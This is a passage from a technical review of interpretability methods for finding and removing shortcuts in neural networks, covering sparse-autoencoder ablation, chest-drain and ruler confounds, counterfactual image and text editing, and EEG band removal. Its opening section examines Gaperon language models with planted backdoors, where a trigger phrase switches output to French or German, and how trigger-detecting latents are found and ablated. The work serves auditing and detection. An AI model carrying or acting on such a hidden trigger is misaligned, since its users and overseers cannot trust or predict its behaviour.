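The Gaperon language models, trained mostly on English and French, contain harmless backdoors. If an English prompt ends with a certain three-word phrase, the model continues in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find out which latents detect the phrase, which carry its signal through the model and which only track the language of the output. Earlier research on the French trigger found that attention heads in early layers combine the phrase at its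 last token. The middle layers then carry the signal at that position, and the final layer turns it into French words.

Antoun and colleagues searched for latents that are active at the end of the phrase but not on general text or ordinary translation requests. The translation requests are an important control because a latent for French could be active on them as well as after the phrase. They scored this selectivity by F1, which is 1 if a latent is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else.

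To test whether the candidate latents affected language switching, the researchers replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and set all of those latents to zero. They compared how often the model switched language with how often it switched under the full reconstruction, so that reconstruction error did not count as an effect of the latents. They reported a result only if the model still switched at least half the time under the full reconstruction, a rule that works like an effect floor. In a separate steering test, they added a latent's direction to the model's activations on prompts without the phrase.

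The table gives results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Some autoencoders were trained on ordinary text, where about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger, and others on enriched text, where about 1% did. JumpReLU and Matryoshka are two autoencoder designs.

| Language and autoencoder | Best F1 | Switching rate when steered | Fall after ablation | Estimated fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
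| French, JumpReLU, enriched | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.79 to 1 |
| French, JumpReLU, ordinary | 0.946 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.38 to 0.76 |
| French, Matryoshka, enriched | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| German, JumpReLU, ordinary | 0.946 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

The last column divides the fall by the switching rate before ablation, which must lie between 0.5 and 1. This calculation assumes that prompts without the phrase almost never continue in the other language. The near-zero rates in some of the steering tests support that assumption.

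The fraction therefore ranges from 0.02 to nearly 1 even when detection is almost perfect. The two French rows with an F1 of 1.000 differ only in the autoencoder's design, so a low fraction may be a fault of the autoencoder and not evidence about the model. Each row's best F1, steering rate and fall can also come from different training runs, which makes the row look somewhat better than any single autoencoder.

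A latent's effect also depended on where it was in the model. Latents in the attention and feed-forward parts often detected the phrase reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Latents in the residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer, had much stronger effects. This fits the earlier finding that the whole signal passes through the residual stream at the end of the phrase, while each attention or feed-forward part adds only some of it. Antoun and colleagues think German was harder to produce because less than 1% of the training text was German.

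The fractions are not exact values of R. Resetting the latents to their values on the prompt without the phrase, while keeping the reconstruction error, would remove two of the differences. The enriched autoencoders also depend on knowing the trigger in advance, and an auditor looking for a hidden trigger would not know it.

### Known features in a toy network

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested autoencoders on a network small enough for every feature to be known. The network compresses 32 inputs into 8 numbers and reconstructs them. After training, it represents 22 inputs well, each with its own direction in the 8 numbers, and drops the other 10. Bal counted a feature as found if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented the feature alone, removed the matching latent and measured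 the change in the output.

In a rerun with fixed random settings, a good autoencoder, with at most 4 active latents at a time, found all 22 features, but two of the matching latents were never active when their feature was present. A deliberately poor autoencoder, which allowed 13 active latents, found 18 features, and three of the matches were never active. On another operating system, rounding differences changed this from 3 of 18 to 4 of 19. The abstract's much higher figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 features. Nearly all of the inactive matches in that count were below the 0.90 limit. Most well-matched latents in the rerun had an effect.

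All five failures have the same geometric cause. Features 1 and 8, for example, point in almost exactly opposite directions, so the good autoencoder represents both with one latent. The latent can't be negative, so it is active for feature 1 and stays at zero for feature 8. Ignoring sign, its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with feature 8's. Removing the latent when feature 8 is present changes nothing, because the latent is already zero. But forcing it to a negative value raises feature 8's output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A better autoencoder would not solve this, since it would learn the line the two features share even more precisely.

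For these five matches, R is exactly 0, because the network reproduces the features (T is not zero) but removing the latents has no effect (M is zero). For the rest, Bal reports how much the feature's own output falls, divided by the average change in the other outputs. The median was 134 for the good autoencoder and 68 for the poor one. This ratio measures how selective the latent is, so a latent that carried only a tenth of its feature's output could still score 134 if removing it barely affected the other outputs. R would be easy to compute here, because the all-zero input would serve as the exact original.

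Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small with 83 hand-written concepts. Only 7 had a latent above the similarity threshold, even after it was lowered to 0.5, and one of those latents was never active when its concept was present. The prompts with and without a concept were not exact pairs, and seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### What the experiments agree on

The table shows how close each experiment came to a recovery fraction.

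| Experiment | What the researchers suppressed | Published measure | Fraction that follows from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *ICON decomposition* | Nothing | Share of variation, accuracy gain | None |
| Joseph and colleagues | 495 latents | Accuracy gain | A at least 0.11 to 0.54 |
| Hufe and colleagues | Up to 10.1% of heads | Accuracy gain | None from the gain alone |
| Liu and colleagues | Selected heads | Accuracy gain | None from the gain alone |
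| Varam and colleagues | A route, by editing weights | Flipped calls, AUC | At least 0.97 of the flips |
| Antoun and colleagues | All candidate latents | Fall in switching rate | 0.02 to 1 |
| Bal | One latent at a time | Selectivity | 0 for five matches |

The experiments most clearly show, as a group, that a feature's response to a pattern poorly predicts its effect on the output. The clean skin network responded to the microscope artefact in its early layers without using it later. Language-model latents detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no influence on the switch. In the toy network, even a nearly perfect geometric match could have no effect. These failures have different causes, so no single improvement in how researchers choose features is likely to prevent them all.

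The large recoveries in the bigger networks all came from interventions on many parts at once. None of these experiments shows that one latent carries most of a shortcut's effect in an image classifier. The best evidence for a single latent is the French steering result, where adding one direction caused up to 95% of prompts to continue in French. But steering can push a latent beyond its normal range, so the result doesn't show that the trigger phrase works through that latent. The results for large groups also need the comparison with random groups of similar strength.

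The three CLIP studies also found that researchers can suppress much of the network's reading while usually losing about one point of accuracy or less on ordinary pictures. Such edits do not always restore normal performance. In the electrocardiogram experiments, they removed nearly all of the artefact's influence, but the networks still recognised infarctions less well than networks that had never learned the shortcut.

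The sizes of the recoveries can't be used to rank the methods, because some are lower limits, some are the best of many runs, and they count different things. For the skin images, the electrocardiograms, the trigger prompts and the toy network, the researchers could compute R with a few more runs, because the unmarked input is available. Computing R is harder for the CLIP photographs with real written words, because photographing the same object again without the word would probably also change the light, the angle and the background.

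## Why exact removal does not carry over to real data

When a photograph from the clinic already contains a ruler, there is no stored version without it, so nobody can compute the ruler's total effect T. The experimenter can still draw rulers on other photographs, but the result then describes drawn rulers, and the network may process real ones differently. More realistic drawing makes the result more likely to hold for real rulers, but it does not supply the missing ruler-free versions of the clinic's photographs.

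Both problems are harder in chest radiographs. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. The tube is clearly visible on a radiograph, so a network trained to diagnose pneumothorax from hospital images may learn to detect the tube instead. It will then tend to miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

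### The same patient without the drain

A ruler lies beside a lesion without changing it, so "the same photograph without the ruler" has a clear meaning even if nobody took that photograph. A drain is in the chest because the lung collapsed, and it changes the lung by letting it expand again. "The same patient without the drain" could therefore mean at least three things. Suppose a network gives the radiograph with the drain a pneumothorax logit of 2.0, and suppose we could somehow obtain each of the other versions:

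| Version without the drain | Logit | T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same moment and same lung, without the drain's shadow | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Before treatment, when the lung was more collapsed | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| If the lung had never collapsed | −1.5 | 3.5 |

Removing only the drain's shadow isolates what the drain adds to the image, as a test for a shortcut requires. Comparing with the same patient before treatment also includes the treatment's effect on the lung, and in this example the drain then seems to lower the score. Comparing with the same patient had they never fallen ill adds the whole effect of the disease. The feature's value also differs between these versions, so the mediated effect M changes along with T. A recovery fraction for a drain therefore has no definite meaning until the experimenter specifies the version.

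The test needs the same radiograph without the drain, which is hard to get except as an image editor's guess. A radiograph taken soon after doctors pull the drain out comes close, but the patient has breathed and moved in between, and the network may respond to that. The drain is easier to remove from an image than the ruler in one respect. X-rays that pass through the drain also pass through the lung behind it, so it resembles a half-transparent mark more than an opaque one. But subtracting its shadow exactly would require knowing how much it absorbed at every pixel and how the hospital's software then processed the image.

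### When every collapsed lung has a drain

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a pneumothorax classifier from using chest drains. They took one image from each of 1,152 patients in CheXpert, a public collection of chest radiographs. Half of the patients had both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half had neither, so a network could fit the training labels equally well by detecting only drains or by detecting the pneumothorax itself.

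The classifier used an existing network, RAD-DINO, to turn each radiograph into a list of 768 numbers, z. Fel and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on z, with logit w·z + b. The test set contained 100 patients, 25 for each combination of drain and disease, and the reported measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among these four groups. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training the same layer on data balanced between the groups raised it to 56.0%.

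To find the shortcut inside the network, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents and kept the 120 that best separated patients with a pneumothorax from those without. Because drain and disease always coincided in the training data, no statistic computed on those images could show which of the 120 responded to drains. They therefore had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, decide, giving it the five training radiographs on which each latent was most active, with the active areas highlighted.

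One prompt named drains as the likely shortcut, and Fel and colleagues used the answers to select 24 latents that seemed to mark tubes or lines. The other prompt did not mention drains and asked only for cues that are not themselves evidence of pneumothorax. It gave 38 latents, including 18 of the same 24. Some of the other 20 responded to electrodes on the patient's chest or to text printed at the edge of the image.

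Next, they used the chosen latents to score 600 radiographs, and paired images with high scores with images that had low scores and the same diagnosis. The average difference within these pairs gave a main direction, and the ways in which the pairs deviated from that average gave further ones. Finally, they retrained the linear layer with a penalty for depending on these directions. In its simplest form, for one direction v of length one, the quantity that training minimises is

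usual error + λ(w·v)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If w·v is zero, moving z along v leaves the logit unchanged.

When Fel and colleagues computed the direction from drain labels, every type of penalty closed most of the gap to balanced training. When they used several directions computed from the language model's choices, some versions matched or exceeded the balanced layer, and eight directions worked better than one.

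The result is promising but rests on few patients. In a group of 25, the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. The method seems to undo much of the damage from the confounded training set, but it does not produce a good test for pneumothorax, since a coin toss would get about 50% in every group. It also benefited indirectly from drain labels. The 600 radiographs were balanced by drain status, and Fel and colleagues chose the number of directions and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation patients with known drain status. A hospital without drain labels could not balance its radiographs or choose settings this way.

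### The quantity that nobody measured

Because the last layer is linear, the mediation formulas for this classifier are short. Let z₁ be the list of numbers for a radiograph with a drain, and z₀ the list for the same radiograph without the drain's shadow. For a single direction v,

T = w·(z₁ − z₀)

M = (w·v)(v·(z₁ − z₀))

The experimenter knows w, v and z₁. He has no z₀, so he can compute neither T nor M for any patient.

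It may seem reasonable to replace z₁ − z₀ with δ, the average difference between patients with drains and patients without. But when v is that same difference scaled to length one, v·δ is just the length of δ, and

M = (w·v)(v·δ) = w·δ = T

The recovery fraction R is then 1 for any network whose logit changes along δ at all, so a value of 1 provides no evidence about this particular network. If δ is computed from new patients, R need not equal 1 exactly, but the problem remains because both averages approach the same difference as the groups grow.

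Retraining does not solve this problem either. A strong penalty pushes w·v towards zero, so almost none of the drain's effect on the new classifier's output passes through the penalised direction. Any effect that remains passes through other directions, and its size is unknown without z₀.

The two radiographs in each pair also came from different patients. Patients with drains may be sicker, have more tubes and electrodes, or be too ill to stand for the radiograph, and δ includes any such differences. Fel and colleagues give two possible reasons why eight directions can beat balanced training: drains vary in side, course and position, or the language model also found other cues that accompany the disease. Radiographs that differed only in the drain would help distinguish these explanations.

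In an experiment with real pairs from the same paper, Fel and colleagues pasted cut-out birds onto land and water backgrounds, with the background always matching the type of bird in training. They computed the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. When they trained the whole network, their penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%. One direction at a time was enough, but they had to recompute it during training because the network began to represent the background along a new direction. The birds and the radiographs differ in too many ways to attribute the better result to the pairs. Still, someone who tuned the method only on the birds might well have chosen a single direction, which was not the best choice for the drains.

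### How natural cues differ from inserted marks

A stamped square looks the same in every image, so it tends to change the network's activations in a similar way each time. One direction can capture much of that change. Drains enter from either side, at different heights and angles, and a network may represent them with several latents. A method that resets one latent can therefore have a high R for the square and a low R for drains, even if the classifier relies equally on both.

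An inserted mark is also unrelated to everything else about the patient, unless the experimenter arranges otherwise. The experimenter chooses at random which images of a class to mark, so the marked patients are on average no sicker than the others in that class. This independence matters whenever the experimenter has to suppress a feature without knowing its original value. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) discuss the green-box experiment's correction, which gives every image the same value along one direction. The correction preserves accuracy on clean images only if the directions for the shortcut and the legitimate evidence are roughly at right angles, and they warn that this may not hold, especially with little data.

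Suppose the disease moves the activations along a direction u and the logit measures the amount of u. If the drain direction v has a cosine similarity of c with u, removing v from the activations also removes c² of the disease's effect on the logit. This is 1% when c = 0.1 and 36% when c = 0.6. In the second case, the experimenter would see a large fall in the logit and might attribute all of it to the drain.

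Delzer and Bender point out that the same concept may mislead the classifier about one class and be valid evidence for another. For example, a drain is a shortcut for pneumothorax but valid evidence for a label such as "medical device present". An inserted mark is not valid evidence for any class, so a test that relies on one cannot show whether removing a shortcut for one class makes the classifier worse at recognizing another.

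An experimenter who inserts a mark knows exactly which images contain it, but with real data it may be unclear which images contain the cue. Many correction methods need these images labeled, and people rarely have time to do it. Delzer and Bender tried to create the labels automatically by clustering heat maps, which show the parts of each image that most affected the classifier's answer. They report that the technique worked poorly on complex features and on datasets with very few counterexamples.

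### Cues that people cannot see

Some cues have no outline in the image, so they can't be erased exactly. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from brain scans, for example, although clinicians generally can't do so reliably. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) studied sex as a shortcut for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They trained networks on 10,000 chest radiographs, of which 4,975 showed women with an effusion, 4,975 showed men without one, and only 25 showed women without one and 25 men with one. On balanced test data, these networks had much lower worst-group accuracy than networks trained on balanced data.

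How well a probe could read the patient's sex from a network did not reliably show whether the network used that information. For one of Achara and colleagues' network designs, the probe's AUC was 0.924 after biased training and 0.909 after balanced training. The gap was wider for another design, with an AUC of 0.877 after biased training and 0.758 after balanced training.

To locate the cue, they divided the radiographs into regions. They ranked the regions by their importance in heat maps for the biased network, the balanced network and a third network trained to predict sex. They then measured the correlation between the biased network's ranking and the sex network's, after accounting for what both shared with the balanced network's. In their main experiments on radiographs, this correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92.

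As Achara and colleagues added more patients who broke the pattern, the correlation for radiographs fell towards zero. In a parallel experiment with hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, it became negative. They interpret the negative values as a sign of a localised cue and the fall to zero as a sign of a diffuse one. They suggest that shadows from breast tissue may contribute to the cue in the radiographs, but caution that this human explanation may not match what the networks use. The evidence for a diffuse cue is indirect because it comes from comparing heat maps rather than from changing the images.

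The lack of an original image without the cue is an even worse problem for a cue like the patient's sex than for a chest drain. No rule specifies which pixels to change to turn a man's radiograph into "the same radiograph" of a woman, and different choices about the ribs, heart and soft tissue would give different total effects.

Without exact removal, a failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Achara and colleagues report that removing the direction for sex from the biased networks did not affect their performance. The networks may not depend on that direction, they may also use sex through other directions, or the estimated direction may be wrong. With an exact pair of inputs, one with the cue and one without, an experimenter could at least measure how much of a known total effect the direction carried. Planting a substitute cue is not easy either, because the experimenter would have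 to know what the original looks like.

### The case for stating assumptions

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should say what would have to be true for a finding about a model's internals to hold elsewhere. They use Pearl's three levels of causal claim: what occurs together, what happens on average after an intervention, and what would have happened to one particular input. They consider claims about particular inputs largely unverifiable unless the experimenter controls the relevant change. An exact pair provides that control, so R is a well-supported claim, but only about that one input.

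They argue that evidence can only rule out explanations that predict different observations. If every text that changes in sentiment also changes in topic, nobody can tell from those texts whether a feature represents sentiment or topic. The training radiographs with drains have the same problem. Fel and colleagues got around it by using outside information, a language model's judgement of what the highlighted areas showed. Without an exact pair, that judgement is an assumption that cannot be checked against the training data.

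In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers who make causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain what changes if it fails. They argue that papers too often report a successful intervention as if its success also showed why it worked. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. A check of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details, which would be unlikely to show one. The ten-paper check is therefore better evidence on this point, even though a single person coded the papers and Lin and Liu selected them by hand. They say their argument does not depend on how common the omission is.

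For drains, the proposal has practical consequences. Suppose an experimenter draws drains on radiographs of untreated patients and finds that a feature carries 75% of their effect. To claim the same for real drains, he needs at least two assumptions:

1. A drawn drain changes the same features as a real one, by similar amounts.
2. The feature's share of the effect is the same in patients who need drains as in the patients on whose radiographs he drew them.

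He can partly test both assumptions. If the feature averages 6.0 on real drains and 5.8 on drawn ones, the first assumption becomes more plausible. If it averages 1.5 on the drawn ones, he should not apply the 75% to real drains. To test the second, he can draw the same drain on radiographs with and without an untreated pneumothorax. If R is 0.75 in healthy lungs and 0.30 in collapsed ones, the disease affects how the network uses the feature, and an average over healthy patients would be misleading. Neither check requires a drain-free version of a radiograph with a real drain, and neither can show that the assumptions hold exactly.

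### Planted tests as a way to reject methods

One can defend testing methods on inserted patterns without claiming that the results generalise. If a method can't find the route by which a bright square affects the classifier's output, when the right answer is known, there seems to be no reason to trust it to find the route for a chest drain. On this view, tests with inserted patterns are useful mainly for eliminating bad methods.

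Joshi and colleagues criticise the related practice of judging work on model internals by its success on well-chosen substitute tasks. They argue that such success means little unless it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the substitute but fail on the real task. This is a good reason not to trust a method merely because it passed a planted test, but it does not address whether to reject a method that fails one.

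A method that passes a planted test may still be unlikely to work on natural cues, though failing can be a strong warning that it won't. As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 100 methods work on natural cues, and that 18 of those 20 pass a planted test, along with 40 of the other 80. Of the 58 methods that pass, only 31% work on natural cues, compared with 20% before the test. Of the 42 that fail, about 5% do.

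This depends on the planted case being easier for methods that work. If only 10 of the 20 good methods passed, the share of good methods would be 20% both among those that passed and among those that failed, so the test would not help us identify good methods. Some planted cases are in fact harder. An autoencoder trained on ordinary radiographs may well have latents for drains, which are common in its training data, but none for a coloured square that an experimenter pasted in. Similarly, Antoun and colleagues reduced French switching less with an autoencoder trained on ordinary text than with one trained on text with more triggers. A researcher who used only the ordinary autoencoder could have blamed the method for a weaker result caused by a shortage of training examples.

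The conclusion to draw from a failure therefore depends on its cause. If a method assigns a strong effect to a mark that the network never learned to use, its scores cannot be trusted for drains either, because drains also appear alongside things that are only correlated with them. If the autoencoder has no latent for the mark, the experimenter should choose a mark that is common in the autoencoder's training data, or retrain the autoencoder, before rejecting the method.

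He can also make the planted case more like the natural one in stages. He might begin with an identical drain in a fixed position, then vary its side and course, draw it across the collapsed part of the lung, and add electrodes and other tubes to the same patients. At each stage he still has every original, so he can check the method's estimates against the exact T and M. Drains always vary on hospital radiographs, so if the estimates become unreliable once the planted drains vary, the method is unlikely to work there.

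## Approximate removal and how far it can be checked

A hospital radiograph that already shows a drain has no stored original without it, so the experimenter has to estimate one. An image generator can remove the drain. For text, a person or a language model can rewrite a sentence without a suspicious word, and for audio, a filter can remove a band of frequencies. Let x̂₀ be the edited version and x₀ the missing original. The experimenter uses x̂₀ in place of x₀, and any difference between them affects the recovery fraction R in two places.

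### How an editing error enters the recovery fraction

Write Y(x) for the output on x without any intervention. The editing error changes the output by

a = Y(x̂₀) − Y(x₀)

The estimated total effect is Y(x₁) − Y(x̂₀), which equals T − a. The edited version also supplies the feature's replacement value. If this value is wrong, the output of the run with the feature reset is wrong too, by

b = Y(x₁, Z(x̂₀)) − Y(x₁, Z(x₀))

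The estimated mediated effect is therefore M − b, and

estimated R = (M − b) / (T − a)

estimated R − R = (R·a − b) / (T − a)

The two errors cancel only if b = R·a, meaning the feature carries the same share of the editing error as it does of the ruler's effect. The table shows how different mistakes affect the earlier ruler example, in which the output is 2.4 with the ruler. It assumes that the feature's contribution and the other contributions add up.

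| What the editor does | Output on edited image | Output with feature reset | Estimated T | Estimated M | Estimated R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restores the original exactly | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Leaves a fifth of the ruler's effect on every route | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Blurs the lesion but gets the feature right | −0.6 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Lowers the feature too far | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.79 |
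| Removes only what the feature responds to | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

An editor that leaves a faint ruler behind makes T too small but may not bias R. The last row is more worrying. Many editors change the image until a second classifier no longer detects the cue. If the feature under test responds to the same evidence as that classifier, the editor can remove this evidence and leave the rest of the ruler's influence in place. R is then close to 1 even if the feature carries much less of the real effect.

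Editing errors matter most when T is small. If a equals T, the estimated total effect is zero, so the effect floor has to be well above the typical editing error. Errors of random sign cancel when T is averaged over many photographs, but an editor that always slightly darkens the lesion biases the average no matter how many photographs are used.

### Painting a cue out of an image

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. To edit an image, the experimenter adds noise to it and lets the model remove the noise in small steps, steering each step towards an image without the cue. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues used this method to remove pacemakers and drains from chest radiographs and rulers from skin photographs. A separate classifier, trained to detect the cue, steered the edits, and a penalty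 kept the image close to the original. From the halfway point, the method also restored the original pixels wherever the edited image had barely changed. This preserves most of the image, but the model generates whatever replaces the removed object.

They trained diagnostic classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased patients had the cue, as did 0%, 25% or 50% of the healthy ones, respectively. They then removed the cue from test images that had it and added it to those that did not. The table gives the average absolute change in the predicted probability of disease.

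| Cue and diagnosis | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, pneumothorax | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The changes rank the classifiers in the right order, as Weng and colleagues set out to show, but the sizes of the changes are harder to interpret. At 50%, rulers no longer predict malignancy in the training data, yet flipping them still moved the prediction by 0.09, nearly half as much as in the fully biased classifier. The average signed changes were only −0.04 for photographs with rulers and −0.03 for those without, so most of the 0.09 came from increases and decreases that offset each other. These changes could be small real effects of rulers or side effects of the edits, and nobody can separate the two without the originals.

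The drain results show how an editor might also underestimate T. The fully biased classifier had an AUC of 0.98 on test data with the same bias and 0.65 on balanced data, so it relied heavily on drains or on something that accompanies them. Adding a drain raised its predicted probability by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The editor may have left traces of the drains, the classifier may also have responded to other equipment, or its probabilities may have been so close to 1 that a fall in the logit barely changed them.

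Weng and colleagues report that most failed edits occur because the detector stops steering the edit as soon as its own prediction flips. They also warn that a generator can reproduce correlations from its training data, so removing a drain can also remove signs of the disease. To reduce this risk, they trained the detectors for the medical images only on diseased patients, which prevents a detector from using disease as evidence for the cue.

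### Generators built on a causal model

Another kind of generator starts from a causal diagram. It models an image as the result of a few recorded attributes, such as age, sex and disease, and a noise term that stands for everything else about that image. In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) edited real images by inferring each image's noise term, changing one attribute, and generating the image again with the same noise. If the diagram has age affecting disease, changing the age can also change the disease.

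This method holds the noise term fixed. Details of the patient can change along with the attribute if the generator infers the noise term badly, if the noise term still contains information about the attribute, or if the attribute is a proxy for something unrecorded. For example, if patients with drains usually have electrodes too and the diagram omits electrodes, removing the drain may also remove the electrodes.

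De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues could check part of this on images of handwritten digits, because a known rule determines how a stroke's thickness affects its brightness. No such rule exists for real scans. When they changed the thickness, the average error in brightness was 1.78, compared with 8.31 for an earlier generator, but the error in thickness was slightly larger, at 0.125 compared with 0.112.

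In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing generator to several collections of radiographs. They used two checks that don't require an original without the edited feature. An edit that changes no attribute should return the same image, and so should an edit followed by its reverse. On a collection that records medical devices, the average differences were 0.018 and 0.019 on a perceptual scale where 0 means identical.

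A generator that never made the requested changes could pass both checks. In their comparison of four generators, one of the type that De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues designed came close to this. When changing a patient's age, it had the best reversal error of the four, 0.000, but missed the requested age by the widest margin. For devices, a separate classifier's output matched the requested presence or absence in only 72.9% of the edited images.

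The edit that changes nothing is more useful as a control. Running the diagnostic classifier on its result shows how much the generator's reconstruction alone moves the logit. The experimenter can then compare the drain-free version with this reconstruction instead of the real radiograph, which removes errors that affect both equally. T is then the drain's effect on the classifier in a reconstructed radiograph, which may differ from its effect in the real one.

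Xing and colleagues also tested classifiers for pleural effusion. Radiographers often take the X-ray from the front when a patient is too ill to stand, and from behind otherwise, so a classifier can use the view as a shortcut. Across ten classifiers trained on increasingly biased data, the share of predictions that changed when the generator flipped the view rose from 11% to 47%. The bias was much less apparent from performance on real images, where all ten had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.84.

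The rise is good evidence that the classifiers came to depend on the view, but the 11% is ambiguous. In a separate evaluation of view flips, a judging classifier's output matched the patient's original effusion status in only 72.6% of the edited images. Some of the mismatches are probably errors by the judging classifier. In others, the generator may have added or removed fluid, in which case a diagnostic classifier would have been right to change its answer.

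The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the attributes and the image. Xing and colleagues accept that real data probably violate this assumption and that it can't be tested from the data alone. They argue that the images can still be useful, and show that training on view-flipped images reduced the classifiers' reliance on the view.

### Rewriting text

For text, a person can take the place of the generator. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*, used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the opinion of the food, while trying to keep everything else the same. They also tried a substitute that takes less work, a different real review that matches the first on every labelled aspect except one. This match fixes only the other labelled aspects, so the writer, dishes, length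 and style can all differ, and T includes the effects of these differences.

Neither substitute guarantees that the two texts align token by token. If they don't, a latent can be reset to its value from the wrong position, which adds to the error b even if the rewriting is perfect.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the rewriting and one part of the checking. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, language models they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed shortcuts as short computer rules, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". GPT-4o then rewrote examples so that the rule no longer applied but the correct answer stayed the same. They used the rule itself to confirm the removal, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the meaning had survived. Rejected edits went back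 to GPT-4o with comments.

Running the rule is a better check than using a classifier because it shows exactly whether the pattern is gone, but it doesn't show what else the edit changed. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the correct answer, so about 6% of edits may have changed the prediction for a legitimate reason. They acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed.

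A shortcut counted as confirmed if removing it lowered the probability of the associated answer significantly and by more than a small minimum. Nine of ten candidates met this test for BERT and six did for RoBERTa. A pattern could correlate strongly with an answer in the training data without the models relying on it. For example, an "always" or "every" in the first sentence with a "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10 for contradiction, but removing this pattern did not have the required effect on either model.

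When a text contained several confirmed patterns, the edits removed them together, so each pattern's measured effect could include the others' contributions. On a set of online comments, all ten candidates passed this joint test for BERT, but only nine passed when the edits removed one pattern and kept the rest. Ravuru and Srivastava treat the joint effect as an upper limit for each pattern. That holds if the patterns push the answer in the same direction, but if one pattern partly cancels another, removing just one of them can change the answer more than removing both.

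Their results for sentiment show how much the replacement matters. They tested 13 patterns in film reviews, mostly words that go with positive or negative opinions, and confirmed none. The average change in probability was below 0.01. They explain that sentiment words are not shortcuts because they are what the task measures. But the edits also had to preserve the sentiment. If GPT-4o replaced "wonderful" with "superb", a classifier that depends heavily on such words would give nearly the same answer. The small effect shows that the classifier treats the replacement like the original word, not that it ignores "wonderful".

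### Removing a frequency band

A filter invents nothing, and running it twice on the same recording gives the same result. It does remove everything in its band, however. Suppose an experimenter adds mains hum v to a heart recording x and then applies a linear filter F:

F(x + v) = F(x) + F(v)

Even if the filter removes the hum completely, so that F(v) is zero, the result is F(x) rather than x, because the filter also removes the heart's own signal in that band. The output error a is then Y(F(x)) − Y(x), which can be large if the classifier uses that part of the signal.

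*From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* examines a related mistake, confusing the effect of what an edit removed with the effect of how much it removed. The researchers removed the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) from electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. As a control, they removed an equally wide band from 30 to 34 Hz. They did this for three networks, three datasets and three depths in each network, giving 27 combinations.

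The effect of each edit was the absolute change in how often each latent of a sparse autoencoder was active, averaged over all latents. The mean ratio of the effect of alpha removal to that of the control was 7.33, and alpha removal had the larger effect in all 27 combinations. These results may not be enough to conclude that the latents represent alpha activity.

But EEGs contain much more power at low frequencies, so the alpha filter also changed the recordings more. Depending on the dataset, it moved the signal 3.4 to 8.3 times as far as the control filter did. To equalise the edits, the researchers mixed the more strongly edited recording with the unedited one. If D is the squared size of the larger edit and D* that of the smaller, the mixture contains a share

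λ = √(D*/D)

of the larger edit. The square root is there because halving an edit divides its squared size by four. In the most unequal dataset, the typical λ for alpha was 0.12.

With matched edits, the mean ratio fell to 1.42 and the median to 1.24, and 19 of the 27 combinations stayed above 1. Most of the apparent preference for alpha had come from the size of the edit. The remaining preference varied between networks, with mean ratios of 1.81 and 1.41 for two networks built for EEGs but only 1.02 for an image network that received the recordings as pictures.

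The remaining effect is modest evidence about alpha. Dividing the average response to removing alpha by the average response to removing the control band, instead of averaging the 27 ratios, gives only 1.17. The study reports an interval of 1.29 to 1.49 for the mean ratio, but this applies only to the people tested, because the three test sets contain 2, 4 and 15 people. Only one control band was used. In a separate test on unedited recordings, the latents that had responded strongly to alpha removal were slightly less active when alpha was stronger in 23 of 27 combinations, so they were not simple alpha detectors.

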